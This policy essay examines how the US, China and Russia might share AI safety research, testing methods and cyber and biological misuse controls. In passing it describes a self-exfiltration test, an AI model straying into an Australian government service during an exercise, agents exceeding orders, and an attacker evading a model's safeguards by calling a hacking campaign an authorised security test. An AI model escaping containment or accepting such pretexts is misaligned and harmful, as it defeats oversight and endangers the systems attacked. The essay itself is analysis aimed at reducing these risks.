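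Sharing a better testing method can reduce accidents or increase them, depending on how many weapons the rival then deploys. Suppose a rival is about to deploy 100 armed drones, each with a 2 per cent chance of a dangerous malfunction in a year, or two malfunctions a year on average. A better testing method would halve the rate. If the rival still deploys 100 drones, sharing the method prevents one malfunction a year. But if its generals were holding back because the drones were unreliable, they might now deploy 300. That would mean three malfunctions a year and a stronger enemy.

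The main question is whether the rival would wait until its technology is reliable or deploy it anyway. Imbrie and Kania leave to later research how much different countries care about reliability, although much of the case for their proposals depends on it. Russia's use of new weapons in Ukraine suggests that a country at war does not wait long. The argument against sharing safety techniques is stronger when the rival is at peace and has cautious commanders.

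What a technique does also matters. The most suitable ones stop a system from acting when something has gone wrong but do little to improve its performance when everything works. CSET's article opens with a scenario in which Poseidon, the Russian nuclear torpedo, strays into another country's waters. American engineers could sensibly tell Russian ones how to make the warhead disable itself when the torpedo's navigation fails. Helping to improve the navigation would also prevent the accident, but it would be foolish because it would make the torpedo a better weapon.

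Many AI safety techniques fail this test. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, people compare a model's answers and developers train the model to produce the kind they prefer. Guest and Williams (2024), in *Topics for track IIs*, a brief for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, note that this makes a model safer and also more useful for whatever its owner has in mind. They suggest three research areas with less of this side effect:

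- preventing accidents when several AI systems interact, as in the stock market "flash crash" of 2010
- keeping AI systems from seeking money or influence that their task does not require
- detecting when a system is behaving abnormally

The first is especially promising for rivals because neither the United States nor China can easily prevent an accident between their systems on its own.

### Imbrie and Kania's proposals

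Imbrie and Kania propose that American, Chinese and Russian officials start by agreeing on definitions of basic concepts and explaining what shapes their decisions about military AI. Definitions matter because Chinese officials use "AI safety" to cover threats to social stability as well as technical failures.

Researchers would then review existing work together and collaborate on a few topics, such as standards for checking the software in self-driving vehicles. Unofficial meetings would discuss specific technical problems, such as reward hacking, in which a system scores well without doing what its designers wanted, and how people can supervise systems whose work they cannot fully check. Talks between armed forces could later cover testing. CSET's article also suggests adding AI safety to the existing US-China and US-Russia dialogues on nuclear and cyber issues.

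The governments would consider an AI equivalent of the permissive action link only after all this. They would first define which research they were willing to share. American, Chinese and Russian experts could then look at fail-safe mechanisms, or at algorithms that supervise other algorithms. According to the article, such sharing might turn out to be one-sided, and the first exchanges would be a way to find out.

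The sequence is sensible because the early steps reveal little and each government can stop if it gets nothing back. But it is slow, and the plan assumes working strategic dialogues, few of which remain. The proposals would also fit civilian technology better than weapons. Carmakers in both countries want customers to trust self-driving cars, but an army gets some benefit from a rival's drones being unreliable, unless one attacks the wrong ship.

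### Four research areas and four risks

Bucknall and colleagues have made the most systematic attempt to sort AI safety research by how safely rivals could share it. They consider four risks. Joint research could advance dangerous capabilities everywhere. It could help a rival more than the country that shares. It could expose secrets about something other than AI, such as weak points in a power grid. The cooperation itself could also give a rival the chance to do harm, for example by planting a backdoor that gives it hidden access to shared software.

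They rate each risk for four areas of research:

| Research area | Advances AI everywhere | Helps the rival more | Exposes other secrets | Allows harmful acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification methods | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols and best practices | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Shared infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
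| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

Verification methods check claims about an AI system, such as how much computing power went into training it. They score well because the parties can agree beforehand on what to check. The Open Skies Treaty, for instance, let countries fly over each other's territory only with sensors of an agreed resolution. Access creates risks, because an inspector in a data centre also sees its security equipment, and a rival that helps write the checking software might build in a way to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the software in public and paying outsiders to find flaws.

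Protocols are written procedures, such as those for deciding when a company must report an accident. They get the lowest rating throughout because they mostly organize common knowledge. The remaining danger is political, since governments and companies often try to write international standards that suit themselves.

Infrastructure includes both shared software for running tests and shared computers, which carry very different risks. The British government's AI Safety Institute published its testing software, Inspect, without revealing national secrets. A large joint computing centre could be used to help design weapons as well as to run safety experiments.

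Evaluations measure what a model can do or is inclined to do. To find a model's limits, testers use elicitation, meaning any prompt, tool or extra training that brings out its best performance. Elicitation methods that work in a test often improve performance elsewhere. Researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its results on many tasks, and developers later built the idea into their products. Unlike tests for false or biased statements, tests for biological or cyber weapons also require expert knowledge that governments keep secret.

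Bucknall and colleagues conclude that verification methods and protocols are the easier areas for cooperation, without ruling out the other two. The conclusion is reasonable but limited, because they compare only the risks and leave the benefits to later work. Protocols rate as low-risk partly because they contain little that is new. By the same measure, joint guidance on guarding warheads would have rated better in 1962 than sharing the permissive action link, though it would have been much less useful.

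All 22 authors also work at Western institutions. Chinese officials might worry more than the authors do about hidden switches in American software, as Pakistani officials worried about nuclear weapon locks.

### Official plans for 2026

The US-China dialogue on AI is supposed to cover evaluations, one of the two harder areas. The Straits Times reported that Bessent, in his speech of 10 November, said he expected the two countries to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". In the terms used by Bucknall and colleagues, this could mean a low-risk comparison of procedures or a much riskier comparison of tests. He did not specify which in his reported remarks, and because he was stating an expectation before a summit, they are not evidence that any testers have met.

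The United States and China may also disagree about what an "exchange" is. In May, Bessent said he did not think the two countries would be discussing AI if China were ahead. He said the administration would put "U.S. best practices, U.S. values" into the guardrails and "roll those out to the world", according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. A leading country can safely teach others, as the United States did with its locks. But Soviet engineers could use the idea of a lock without accepting American values, and Chinese officials would want to be able to do the same with AI safety techniques.

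Five days after the Shenzhen summit, Gilad Abiri (2026) argued in an opinion article for the Chinese news outlet Caixin that the next topic should be what developers must do before they release a system. This goes further than Bessent's plan, because two governments can compare tests without requiring any company to run them. The Trump administration has been reluctant to impose such requirements. Comparing tests would still be useful preparation, because a rule requiring "adequate testing" means little until each side knows what the other considers adequate.

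### What unofficial dialogues have produced

Scientists have gone further than governments, though mostly in written statements. The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together senior researchers from China and the West. In Beijing in March 2024, they agreed on "red lines" that no AI system should cross, such as copying or improving itself without human approval, or helping someone build weapons of mass destruction. In Venice that September, they called for research on verification. Bucknall and colleagues cite that call as one reason for including verification in their paper. In Shanghai in July 2025, the researchers urged governments to require developers to show that their most advanced models are safe before deployment.

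The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing hold a separate dialogue on AI and international security, whose interim report came out in April 2024. Brookings also hosted a discussion in October 2026 on practical steps for the official talks, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026).

These meetings have produced common language and personal contacts, but it is hard to show that they have produced much else. Bessent's plan resembles what the scientists had recommended, but almost any sensible first agenda would. CSET's article noted years ago that no single office in the US government seemed to keep track of such dialogues. A useful idea from a meeting in Venice could easily fail to reach the officials who needed it.

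Ordinary research collaboration may matter as much. Bucknall and colleagues report that China overtook Britain in 2017 as the largest foreign partner of American AI safety researchers, although most American papers on the subject have no foreign co-author.

Some safety methods are awkward to share, even among scientists who trust one another, because they could also be used for censorship. Guest and Williams point out that the Chinese government requires generative AI to uphold "core socialist values". A filter that recognises requests for nerve gas recipes could be retrained on different examples to recognise requests for banned political history.

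Russia is largely missing from these efforts. It did not sign the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, in which the United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union promised to cooperate on AI safety, and it does not take part in the US-China dialogue. Guest and Williams write about American and Chinese participants, and Bucknall and colleagues use the same two countries as a case study. Imbrie and Kania did include Russian experts, but that was before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

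In its June 2026 paper on military AI, Russia accepts talks on definitions and voluntary exchanges of information, which matches Imbrie and Kania's first step. But it rejects international discussion of reliability, which is what testing measures. Russia's absence matters little for tests of the leading models, since Russian companies make none of them, but it matters much more for fail-safe devices on weapons such as Poseidon.

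### Sharing one test

Guest and Williams divide dangerous capabilities into offensive ones, such as knowing how to make a biological weapon, and evasive ones, which would help an AI system escape human oversight. They think rivals can share more about tests for evasive capabilities, because it is hard to imagine a country attacking another with a model that disobeys everyone.

Take a test of whether a model can copy itself to a server that its developer does not control. Engineers build an imitation network, with false passwords and imitation servers, and tell the model to get out. They run it many times, adding tools and training to see how well it could do, and compare its best results with a limit set in advance. American and Chinese testers could divide the test roughly like this:

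| Part of the test | Share it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The danger it looks for and the result that should stop a release | Yes | Both sides need the same definition, and it contains no technical secrets |
| Rules on who runs the test and how much access they get | Yes | These are matters of management |
| Software for the imitation network | Mostly | Similar tools are already public, but details copied from a company's real network should come out |
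| Number of runs and methods of scoring | Yes | They make results comparable and do not improve the model |
| The exact tasks | Some | A developer could train its model to pass tasks it had seen |
| Elicitation methods | Published ones only | They could also produce a better agent for hacking or other work |
| Results for unreleased models | No | They show how far ahead or behind a country is |
| Records of how a model got past safeguards | No | They are instructions for doing it again |

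Testers could share far fewer parts of an AI test on biological weapons. A reader could learn from the questions alone which steps experts consider difficult, and from the marking scheme how to complete them. Testers could still share their definitions and their rules on access.

The distinction Guest and Williams drew between evasive and offensive capabilities has also become less clear. A model that can copy itself from server to server unnoticed has much in common with a computer worm, which an intelligence agency might want. Guest and Williams acknowledge part of this problem when they warn that tests of whether a model can act on its own could help people build better agents.

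Even a careful conversation can reveal sensitive information. If an American tester asks how to handle a model that recognises the imitation network, a Chinese colleague may conclude that an American company has such a model. Testers can reduce this risk by setting the agenda in advance and keeping to published research, but they will then miss what the companies have learned most recently.

It may be best to start by sharing methods for keeping the model inside the imitation network. The OpenAI model that entered an Australian government service in June 2026 was in a training and evaluation exercise at the time, so a test can itself cause the accident it is meant to prevent. A checklist for sealing a test network, covering internet connections, real passwords and who can shut the model down, would protect the other country's computers as well as the tester's own. It would add almost nothing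 to the model's abilities. Companies would only have to leave out known, unfixed security holes in their own networks.

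## The 2015 US-China cyber agreement and AI-enabled attacks by states

A sealed test network can stop an AI agent from breaking into foreign computers by mistake, but most break-ins are deliberate. American, Chinese and Russian agencies hack one another for intelligence, and none of the three governments has offered to stop. In 2015, however, the United States and China agreed not to hack for business secrets to help their own companies.

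### How the threat of sanctions produced a promise

Chinese hackers had spent years copying designs and other secrets from American firms. *Redline Drawn* (2016), by the security company FireEye, describes the American response. In February 2013 investigators publicly traced a long campaign of theft to a unit of the Chinese army. President Barack Obama prepared to raise the matter with Xi that June, but Edward Snowden's disclosures about American spying weakened his position. In May 2014 the Justice Department indicted five Chinese officers, the first foreign officials it had charged with commercial hacking. In April 2015 Obama signed an order that allowed sanctions on hackers and on companies involved in their work.

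By the end of August, a few weeks before Xi's first state visit, newspapers were reporting that the administration was preparing sanctions on Chinese companies. Officials argued over whether to impose them at once or use the threat of them to win a concession, according to GigaLaw's *Obama Administration Debates Cyberwarfare Sanctions Against China* (2015). Xi sent his security chief, Meng Jianzhu, to Washington for four days of talks. After the talks ended with an all-night meeting, the administration put the sanctions on hold but did not rule them out, Fortune (2015) reported. On 16 September Obama was still calling the theft "an act of aggression that has to stop", according to the Congressional Research Service.

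Nine days later Obama and Xi announced that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property". The promise applied to theft "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors", as reproduced in Conventus Law (2015). The two governments also agreed to answer each other's requests for help with hacking cases and to review the answers at high-level meetings twice a year.

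The agreement did not cover ordinary espionage. American officials had discovered that year that hackers, apparently Chinese, had copied government personnel files on about 22 million people, and the agreement would not have forbidden this. It also did not require the United States to change its behaviour. Obama said at the press conference that his government did not spy for commercial gain, according to the transcript from the USC US-China Institute. China agreed to give up a profitable practice, and in return it mainly avoided punishment.

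### Whether China kept its promise

For its 2016 study, FireEye followed 72 groups that it believed worked from China or for Chinese interests. It found 262 break-ins since early 2013, 182 of them at American organisations. The monthly count, which apparently includes each break-in in every month it continued, fell from more than 70 in April 2014 to fewer than five in May 2016, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016). Security executives and government advisers concluded that China seemed to be keeping its word, according to Fortune's *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016).

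FireEye was more cautious about crediting the agreement, because the decline had begun in mid-2014, more than a year earlier. Intrusions fell further just before Xi's visit, perhaps because China wanted to avoid embarrassment. After the agreement, 13 groups still broke into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan. FireEye gave several causes for the overall decline: Xi was centralising military hacking and punishing officials who used state resources for their own ends, researchers had exposed Chinese operations, and the US government was applying pressure. John Carlin, who had overseen the Justice Department's cases, pointed to the 2014 indictments as a cause, according to MIT Technology Review's *The Decline in Chinese Cyberattacks*.

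The timing of the decline fits the indictments and Xi's reforms better than it fits the agreement. The decline may also have been smaller than it appeared, because FireEye could count only the break-ins it detected, and the remaining hackers had become more selective.

The improvement did not last. Security firms saw Chinese groups target American technology companies again from mid-2017, according to the US Trade Representative's *Update Concerning China's Acts, Policies and Practices Related to Technology Transfer* (2018). In November 2018 Attorney General Jeff Sessions said of the 2015 promise, "Obviously that commitment has not been kept." Rob Joyce of the National Security Agency also described a resurgence over the previous year.

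The trade office was hardly neutral, because it was defending new tariffs on about $250 billion of Chinese goods. One of its main pieces of evidence was an indictment of Chinese intelligence officers and their hackers for stealing jet engine technology, but the hacking in that case ended in May 2015, before the agreement. An indictment from December 2018 is better evidence. It charged two members of the hacking group APT10, which prosecutors linked to China's Ministry of State Security, over a campaign that had continued into that year. The security firms' reports also predate the tariffs, so the trade war cannot explain why the theft resumed. China, or at least some of its agencies, had probably broken the promise within two years.

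The threat of punishment seems to have restrained Chinese theft more than the promise itself did. A stolen engine design can save a company years of work, but in 2015 the United States could name the thieves and credibly threaten a punishment that outweighed the gains. Once that threat faded, China had little reason to keep the promise. The leaders of the Group of 20 adopted the same principle that November, so American officials could later accuse China of breaking a rule that it had accepted twice.

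The agreement's wording made cheating easier because whether an intrusion was a violation depended on its motive. FireEye found intruders at an American technology company gathering files on navigation software, which could be used in an airliner or a missile. Nobody outside the Chinese government could tell which use was intended. The word "knowingly" caused a similar problem, since some of the hackers were contractors, patriots or criminals whom the government may or may not have directed. Compliance with a ban on entering certain computers for any reason would have been easier to judge, but neither government wanted to give up that much spying.

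### Promises to spare infrastructure

American and Russian officials instead tried to reduce the risk of misunderstanding. In June 2013, besides the hotline and notices, they agreed to have their computer emergency teams share technical information about malicious software and set up a joint working group. The United States suspended the group after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014. In 2016 Russian military intelligence stole and leaked Democratic Party emails. The 2013 measures could do little about this because they were meant to prevent misunderstandings, and American officials understood what was happening.

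At the UN, experts from 20 countries, including the United States, China and Russia, agreed on 11 voluntary norms in July 2015. One is that a state should not intentionally damage another's critical infrastructure by hacking. On 23 December the General Assembly called on all states to follow the norms. The same day, hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, an attack that the American and British governments later blamed on Russian military intelligence.

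UN members have since reaffirmed the norms, but the infrastructure norm doesn't clearly cover breaking into networks to prepare to do damage later. In February 2024 American agencies reported that a Chinese group, Volt Typhoon, had hidden in the networks of American power, water and transport companies, in some cases for at least five years.

President Biden tried a more direct approach in Geneva in June 2021, when he gave Putin a list of 16 kinds of infrastructure that he said should be off limits to attack. It was the US government's standard list, which includes hotels and stadiums as well as power stations, and it covered so much of the economy that the United States could hardly have retaliated for every attack on it. Putin did not publicly accept it. The two governments began talks on hacking, which ended after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. In January 2024 hackers made a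 water tank overflow in Muleshoe, Texas, a minor attack on one of the listed sectors. The security firm Mandiant linked them to Russian military intelligence. Russia may have avoided worse attacks, but fear of retaliation would explain that at least as well as Biden's list.

### What AI changes

In early July 2026 someone attacked Taiwan's government with up to eight AI agents. Lee (2026) reports in *Dark models* that over four days the agents mapped 21 government systems, took over at least 85 accounts and copied more than 2,500 personnel records, then turned towards the nuclear safety agency and several energy companies. The attacker had built the tool from two free agent programs and got past the AI model's safeguards by calling the operation an authorised security test. The agents corrected their own mistakes with little human steering, according to SecureWorld's *Inside the First Confirmed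 Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government* (2026).

This theft took far fewer records than the 2015 one. The important difference is how much skilled labour each required. Lee also reports that, according to the Taiwanese security firm TeamT5, Chinese state-affiliated groups more than doubled their attacks after they started using DeepSeek and other open models to scout targets and write malicious software. Chinese contractors had automated much of their scouting with ordinary programming years earlier, so AI is speeding up an existing trend.

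On 4 December, US officials told the New York Times that they suspected hackers tied to China of using an AI tool called Artex to break into the networks of several US agencies, including sensitive ones at the CIA and FBI. The tool lets its users attack many organisations in quick succession, according to AsiaOne's *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026). The Chinese government routinely denies such accusations. Even if this one is correct, the operation was ordinary espionage, which the 2015 agreement allowed.

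Agents can also go beyond their orders, as the OpenAI model did when it entered an Australian government service. Simpler software has done this too. In 2017 Russian military hackers released the destructive program NotPetya in Ukraine, and it spread to shipping and drug companies around the world and even to firms in Russia. An agent can also choose new targets. If a government sent an agent to read military emails and it also copied a company's engine designs, the government could truthfully say that it had not "knowingly" supported the theft. A new agreement would have to make each government responsible for whatever its agents do.

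In September 2026, American and Chinese experts proposed a related rule that would require human control over consequential cyberattacks, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis*. An officer cannot approve each of the thousands of steps that eight agents take, so the rule would probably require officers to approve the target and the kind of damage allowed. It would also have to cover operations that begin as spying, because nobody knows at the start which will become consequential.

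It is also getting harder to tell who is behind an attack. FireEye's 2016 study lists the clues its analysts relied on, including the language settings in malicious software and the hackers' working hours and mistakes. An AI agent can work all night and write in any language. The Israeli firm Dream, which investigated the attack on Taiwan, could not determine which model the attacker had used. It described the operator as Chinese-speaking but blamed no specific group, according to OODA Loop's *China-Linked Hacker Shows AI Capabilities in APAC Attack*. Lee adds that the companies behind Chinese models do not report criminal misuse of them.

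AI-enabled attacks leave some new evidence, however. In June 2026 researchers at the security firm Hunt.io found 13 servers in Hong Kong holding attack scripts and the operators' logs. The logs helped show how Chinese hackers had used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, alongside DeepSeek, according to SC Media's *Chinese actors leverage AI tools for automated cyberattacks on government* (2026). A company such as Anthropic may also have records of what a customer asked for. Careful states will presumably learn to run open models on their own machines, where no outside company keeps a record.

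Investigators will therefore still identify many attackers, though perhaps only after weeks or months. That is soon enough to impose sanctions for stolen trade secrets, but the experts interviewed by Baptista and Chen warn that it is too late if the break-in affects a country's nuclear forces, because the government might have only minutes to decide whether a rival has attacked.

### Putting nuclear command off limits

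The experts' September proposals would also make attacks on nuclear systems a red line. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, had already argued in 2014 that the United States, China and Russia should promise not to attack one another's nuclear command and control. Nextgov's *Are Cyber Arms Control Agreements Imminent or Impossible?* (2018) describes a later version in which the three countries might eventually share intelligence about anyone else who tried to steal or disable nuclear technology. American and Russian experts worked on similar norms for NTI's *Reducing Cyber Risks to Nuclear Weapons* (2023).

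All three countries have good reason to want such a rule. A government whose warning screens go blank cannot be sure whether the cause is a fault, a spy's mistake or the start of a nuclear attack. Klare (2019), in *Cyber Battles, Nuclear Outcomes?*, points out that the 2018 US nuclear posture review classed a cyberattack on nuclear command as a "non-nuclear strategic attack". That meant it might justify a nuclear response, and the expert group Deep Cuts finds similar language in Russian policy. An attacker also needs the other side's communications to work, because a leader who has lost contact with missile crews cannot order them to hold fire.

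New START is a partial precedent. It barred the United States and Russia from interfering with the satellites and other means that each used to check on the other's weapons, but that protection ended with the treaty.

Each side would forgo intelligence under such an agreement. A spy inside a rival's command network might learn that its missile crews are only on exercise, which would be reassuring, or that they are preparing to fire. Each side would also give up the option of disabling enemy missiles before launch, which military planners want to keep. The United States has the most to lose if its hackers are the best, and China has the most reason to fear them because its arsenal is the smallest of the three.

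A narrower promise would ban damage and allow spying, but the victim would struggle to tell whether an intruder was there to spy or to sabotage. Both have to break in, stay hidden and learn how the network operates, and a spy could often do damage with one further command. The choice of target sometimes indicates the purpose. American agencies concluded that Volt Typhoon was preparing for sabotage partly because the networks it chose held little worth stealing. That reasoning does not work for nuclear command networks, which hold a great deal worth stealing.

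The limits of nuclear command are also hard to define. Acton, McDonald and Vaddi warn that a conventional war between the United States and China or Russia could escalate by mistake because countries use some of the same command and warning systems for nuclear and conventional forces. An attack meant to cripple conventional missiles might also disable nuclear ones. If China declared all its missile networks off limits, the United States would probably refuse, since it would want to attack some of them in a war over Taiwan. An exact list of protected networks would settle the question, but it would also help enemies find them.

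Negotiators could choose among three versions of the promise:

| Promise about nuclear command | What each side gives up | What the victim could conclude from finding an intruder |
|---|---|---|
| No damage | The option of disabling it in a war | Little, because spies use the same access |
| No intrusion of any kind | That option and the intelligence | A breach, if it can tell who sent the intruder |
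| No entry by an AI agent without a senior official's approval | Very little | Either someone approved the entry or an agent disobeyed |

A ban on all intrusion would do the most good, but it shares the main weakness of the 2015 agreement, which is that cheating would be valuable and hard to trace. The rule on AI agents would leave most of the danger in place, since human hackers could go on spying. But a government would gain almost nothing by breaking it, because no intelligence chief wants software to enter a rival's launch network without orders. An agency could also follow the rule without exchanging any secrets. It would keep its own list of networks that agents must avoid, and program them to stop and report if they found anything that looked nuclear.

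Neither side could verify compliance with the rule, which would not bind North Korea or a criminal gang whose intrusion looked like a great power's. A government that found an intruder would still need to ask the suspected government about it quickly. The 1971 accidents agreement already obliges the United States and Russia to report some interference with their missile-warning systems. The three governments could extend that duty to China and make clear that it covers AI agents, giving the accused government a chance to shut down its software before the victim decided how to respond.

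## Keeping dangerous AI capabilities from terrorists and criminals

Promises between governments about their own hackers don't stop criminal gangs or terrorist groups. But rivals can also agree to keep a dangerous capability from others. The United States and the Soviet Union did this with nuclear weapons for more than twenty years while continuing to build their own.

### Nuclear rules for everyone else

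Under the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty of 1968, the five countries that had tested a nuclear weapon by 1967 promise not to give nuclear weapons to anyone, and the other members promise not to accept or build them. For the two superpowers, this mostly formalized what they were already doing. Selezneva (2025), in *Negotiations on Articles I & II of NPT*, writes that both had declined to share nuclear weapons since the start of the nuclear era, although the Soviet Union wavered in the late 1950s and promised to help China get them.

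The treaty did require concessions from both sides. American officials had considered a NATO fleet armed with nuclear missiles and run by crews from several member countries, and Soviet leaders feared it would bring West Germany closer to a bomb. Between 1964 and 1966, according to CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023), the two governments reached an understanding that kept NATO's existing arrangements and denied West Germany a nuclear force of its own. Alberque (2017), a NATO arms control official, has shown that they then wrote the treaty together to fit those arrangements. The United States gave up the fleet, and the Soviet Union accepted the American bombs already in Europe. Neither had to scrap any weapons, and the Soviet stockpile roughly quadrupled over the next two decades.

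After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, American officials wanted stricter export rules. War on the Rocks' *The Good Old Days of the Cold War* recounts that Henry Kissinger's staff advised him to bring in the Soviet Union first, because its nuclear export policy was at least as strict as the American one. This led to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which now has 48 members. In August 1977, Soviet officials told the United States about a test site that South Africa was building in the Kalahari Desert, probably at some risk to a spy. Western pressure stopped the test, though South Africa later built six bombs. Countries without nuclear weapons complained of "superpower collusion". China saw the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty the same way for years and joined it only in 1992.

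All three rivals later applied the same idea to terrorists. In February 2004 the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan admitted selling nuclear technology abroad. That April the UN Security Council unanimously adopted resolution 1540, which requires every state to outlaw private trade in nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and to guard the materials used to make them. China voted for it after the United States dropped a passage on intercepting ships. The resolution sets no penalty for a government that does little, and its committee mostly collects national reports.

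The countries that write rules like these give up little, because most of the restrictions fall on others. They also have a reason not to cheat, since a government that armed a terrorist group could not be sure where the weapon would end up. But the United States and the Soviet Union could make such rules work because they controlled most of the dangerous technology.

### The treaty the Soviet Union broke

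The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which bound the superpowers themselves, was much less successful. It banned the development and stockpiling of biological weapons but provided for no inspections. The Soviet government soon set up a secret weapons programme behind a civilian organisation called Biopreparat, and it came to employ tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted the real cause only in 1992. Satellites were little help in detecting violations because a laboratory that makes vaccines can look much like one that makes weapons.

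The United States still trades accusations with both Russia and China. The US government says that Russia still has an offensive biological weapons programme. In 2022 Russia accused the United States of biological weapons work in Ukrainian laboratories, and only China joined it in voting for a Security Council investigation. The Trump administration blames a Chinese laboratory for COVID-19, while Chinese officials have pointed to an American army laboratory in Maryland.

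### What AI offers a terrorist or a thief

Few terrorists have had the skill to make a biological weapon. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, had money and trained scientists, but its earlier attempts to spread anthrax and botulinum toxin failed. An AI model might make up for such a group's lack of experience by explaining why an experiment went wrong.

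In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each put stronger safeguards on a new model because they could not rule out that it would help a novice make a biological weapon. An OpenAI model outscored most of the expert virologists who took the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of practical laboratory questions published that year. This is limited evidence that the model could help a terrorist make a weapon, because the terrorist would also need materials, equipment and hands-on laboratory skill. Jack Goldsmith, an AI governance specialist at the University of Technology Sydney, argues that governments have largely neglected the biological risk from freely available models, and that the United States and China both have an interest in managing it.

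The evidence on hacking is more direct. In late September and early October 2026, someone broke into several of South Korea's largest banks within a few days. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) cites public reports that the attacker used a free Chinese security-testing tool running on a DeepSeek model. AI also helps less ambitious criminals. Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors* describes software that poses as a colleague and writes each victim a convincing personal message.

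### What a joint measure could contain

The most practical measure against biological weapons is screening DNA orders. A laboratory that needs a gene usually sends the sequence to a company, which builds it. Screening software compares the order with the genes of dangerous organisms, and staff check who the customer is. This works only if nearly all suppliers do it, because a customer turned away by a company in Boston can try one in Shenzhen.

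Screening still has large gaps. In 2024, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported that 36 of 38 suppliers had shipped them disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus, which they had ordered with the FBI's knowledge. Governments could verify an agreement in a similar way, by placing harmless test orders with each other's companies and counting how many went through.

Warnings about misuse would cover people who switch from one company's model to another's. If a Chinese company blocks a user who wants help growing a pathogen, and he then opens an account with an American company, neither company sees both attempts. A warning could include his payment details and the subject of his request without revealing how either company detected it.

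Companies can also restrict who uses a model. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its Mythos Preview model from the public because of its hacking ability and gave it to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. In June the company released a model of the same class to everyone, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. Chinese officials have reason to dislike restricted access. A Chinese power company could not count on being selected, so a measure that protects Americans might leave it more exposed to hacking. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) reports that the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, named Mythos as a sign of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking.

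| Measure | What each government would do | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| DNA screening | Require suppliers to check sequences and customers | Small suppliers, and laboratory machines that make DNA on the spot |
| Misuse warnings | Report people who seek help with a biological weapon | A government could add its political opponents to the list |
| Restricted access | Have companies vet users of the strongest hacking and biology functions | Each country would distrust the other's users |
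| Tests before open release | Hold back downloadable models that pass an agreed limit | The cost would fall mostly on Chinese companies |
| Arrests | Prosecute hackers who attack the other country | Russia protects some of them |

### Two views of the prospects

In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao Qian (2026), deputy director of a security centre at Tsinghua University, describes misuse by non-state groups as "perhaps most promising" as a topic for early cooperation. Xiao would begin with hacking and biology. Experts have already discussed many of the technical questions in unofficial talks, so Xiao considers the main obstacles political.

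American and Chinese officials have expressed similar aims. In May, Bessent said the talks would look for ways "to make sure nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models", Semafor reported. The newsletter aisafetychina pointed out that the Chinese announcement did not include this aim. But in September, Xi proposed that the two countries "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI", according to the Chinese account quoted in *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026).

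In CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026), published four months before Xiao's commentary, Jacob Stokes and Daniel Remler are more doubtful about talks on misuse. They say that distrust over COVID-19 and China's use of AI against dissidents both complicate such talks, and they would rather start with military AI.

Resolution 1540 is evidence that distrust over COVID-19 need not prevent an agreement on DNA screening. On 2 November 2022, the Security Council rejected Russia's request for an investigation of the Ukrainian laboratories. On 30 November, during the war in Ukraine, it unanimously extended the resolution's committee for ten years. Renewing a committee is easy, but the vote suggests that governments can quarrel about laboratories and still support a rule that doesn't require them to open any. DNA screening would mostly affect commercial suppliers. Distrust over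 COVID-19 would be a much bigger problem for an agreement that required visits to research institutes or the exchange of virus samples.

The point about dissidents is stronger. Chen's list of dangers from AI began with people who use it to "fabricate political rumors", and Xiao's proposals include joint responses to disinformation. American officials could not help the Chinese police find the author of a rumour. An agreement against "misuse" in general would risk requests for that kind of help, so one that named biological weapons would be safer.

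Xiao's optimism also depends on conditions that neither government has met. Xiao asks them to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before talks, but the US Commerce Department tightened chip controls three days before the Shenzhen summit. Trump and Xi announced no measure against misuse at either the September or the Shenzhen summit.

### Models that anyone can download

The developer of an open-weight model publishes the model's weights, the numbers learned in training, so that anyone can run the model on their own computers. The developer then cannot see what people ask the model, refuse requests, close accounts or take the model back. An agreement could cover future models but would do nothing about those that criminals already have.

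American officials worry most about the newest open model from Zhipu, a Chinese company also known as Z.ai. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, an American developer reported in September that the model could build complete tools for breaking into computers at a level comparable to Mythos Preview. Users can also remove its safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. If the comparison is right, holding back Mythos Preview only delayed the spread of this capability by about five months, though that is enough time for defenders to repair a lot of software.

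The comparison may overstate Zhipu's ability, since it comes from a competitor. In July a British-American study scored Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, at 32.2 per cent for hacking ability, while the top American models averaged 76.2, according to *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). But the US National Institute of Standards and Technology also rated Zhipu's model the most capable open-weight model for hacking so far.

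A general limit on open release would hurt China far more than the United States, because the leading American companies mostly sell access to models on their own servers, while Chinese companies attract foreign users by giving models away. China's State Council wants an open-source ecosystem with "international influence". The House investigators complain that the United States has no competitive open alternative, and their first group of recommendations is to build one. That would reduce dependence on China but not misuse, since a criminal could download an American open model just as easily. Chinese officials could reasonably suspect that American officials who talk about terrorists are partly concerned about market share.

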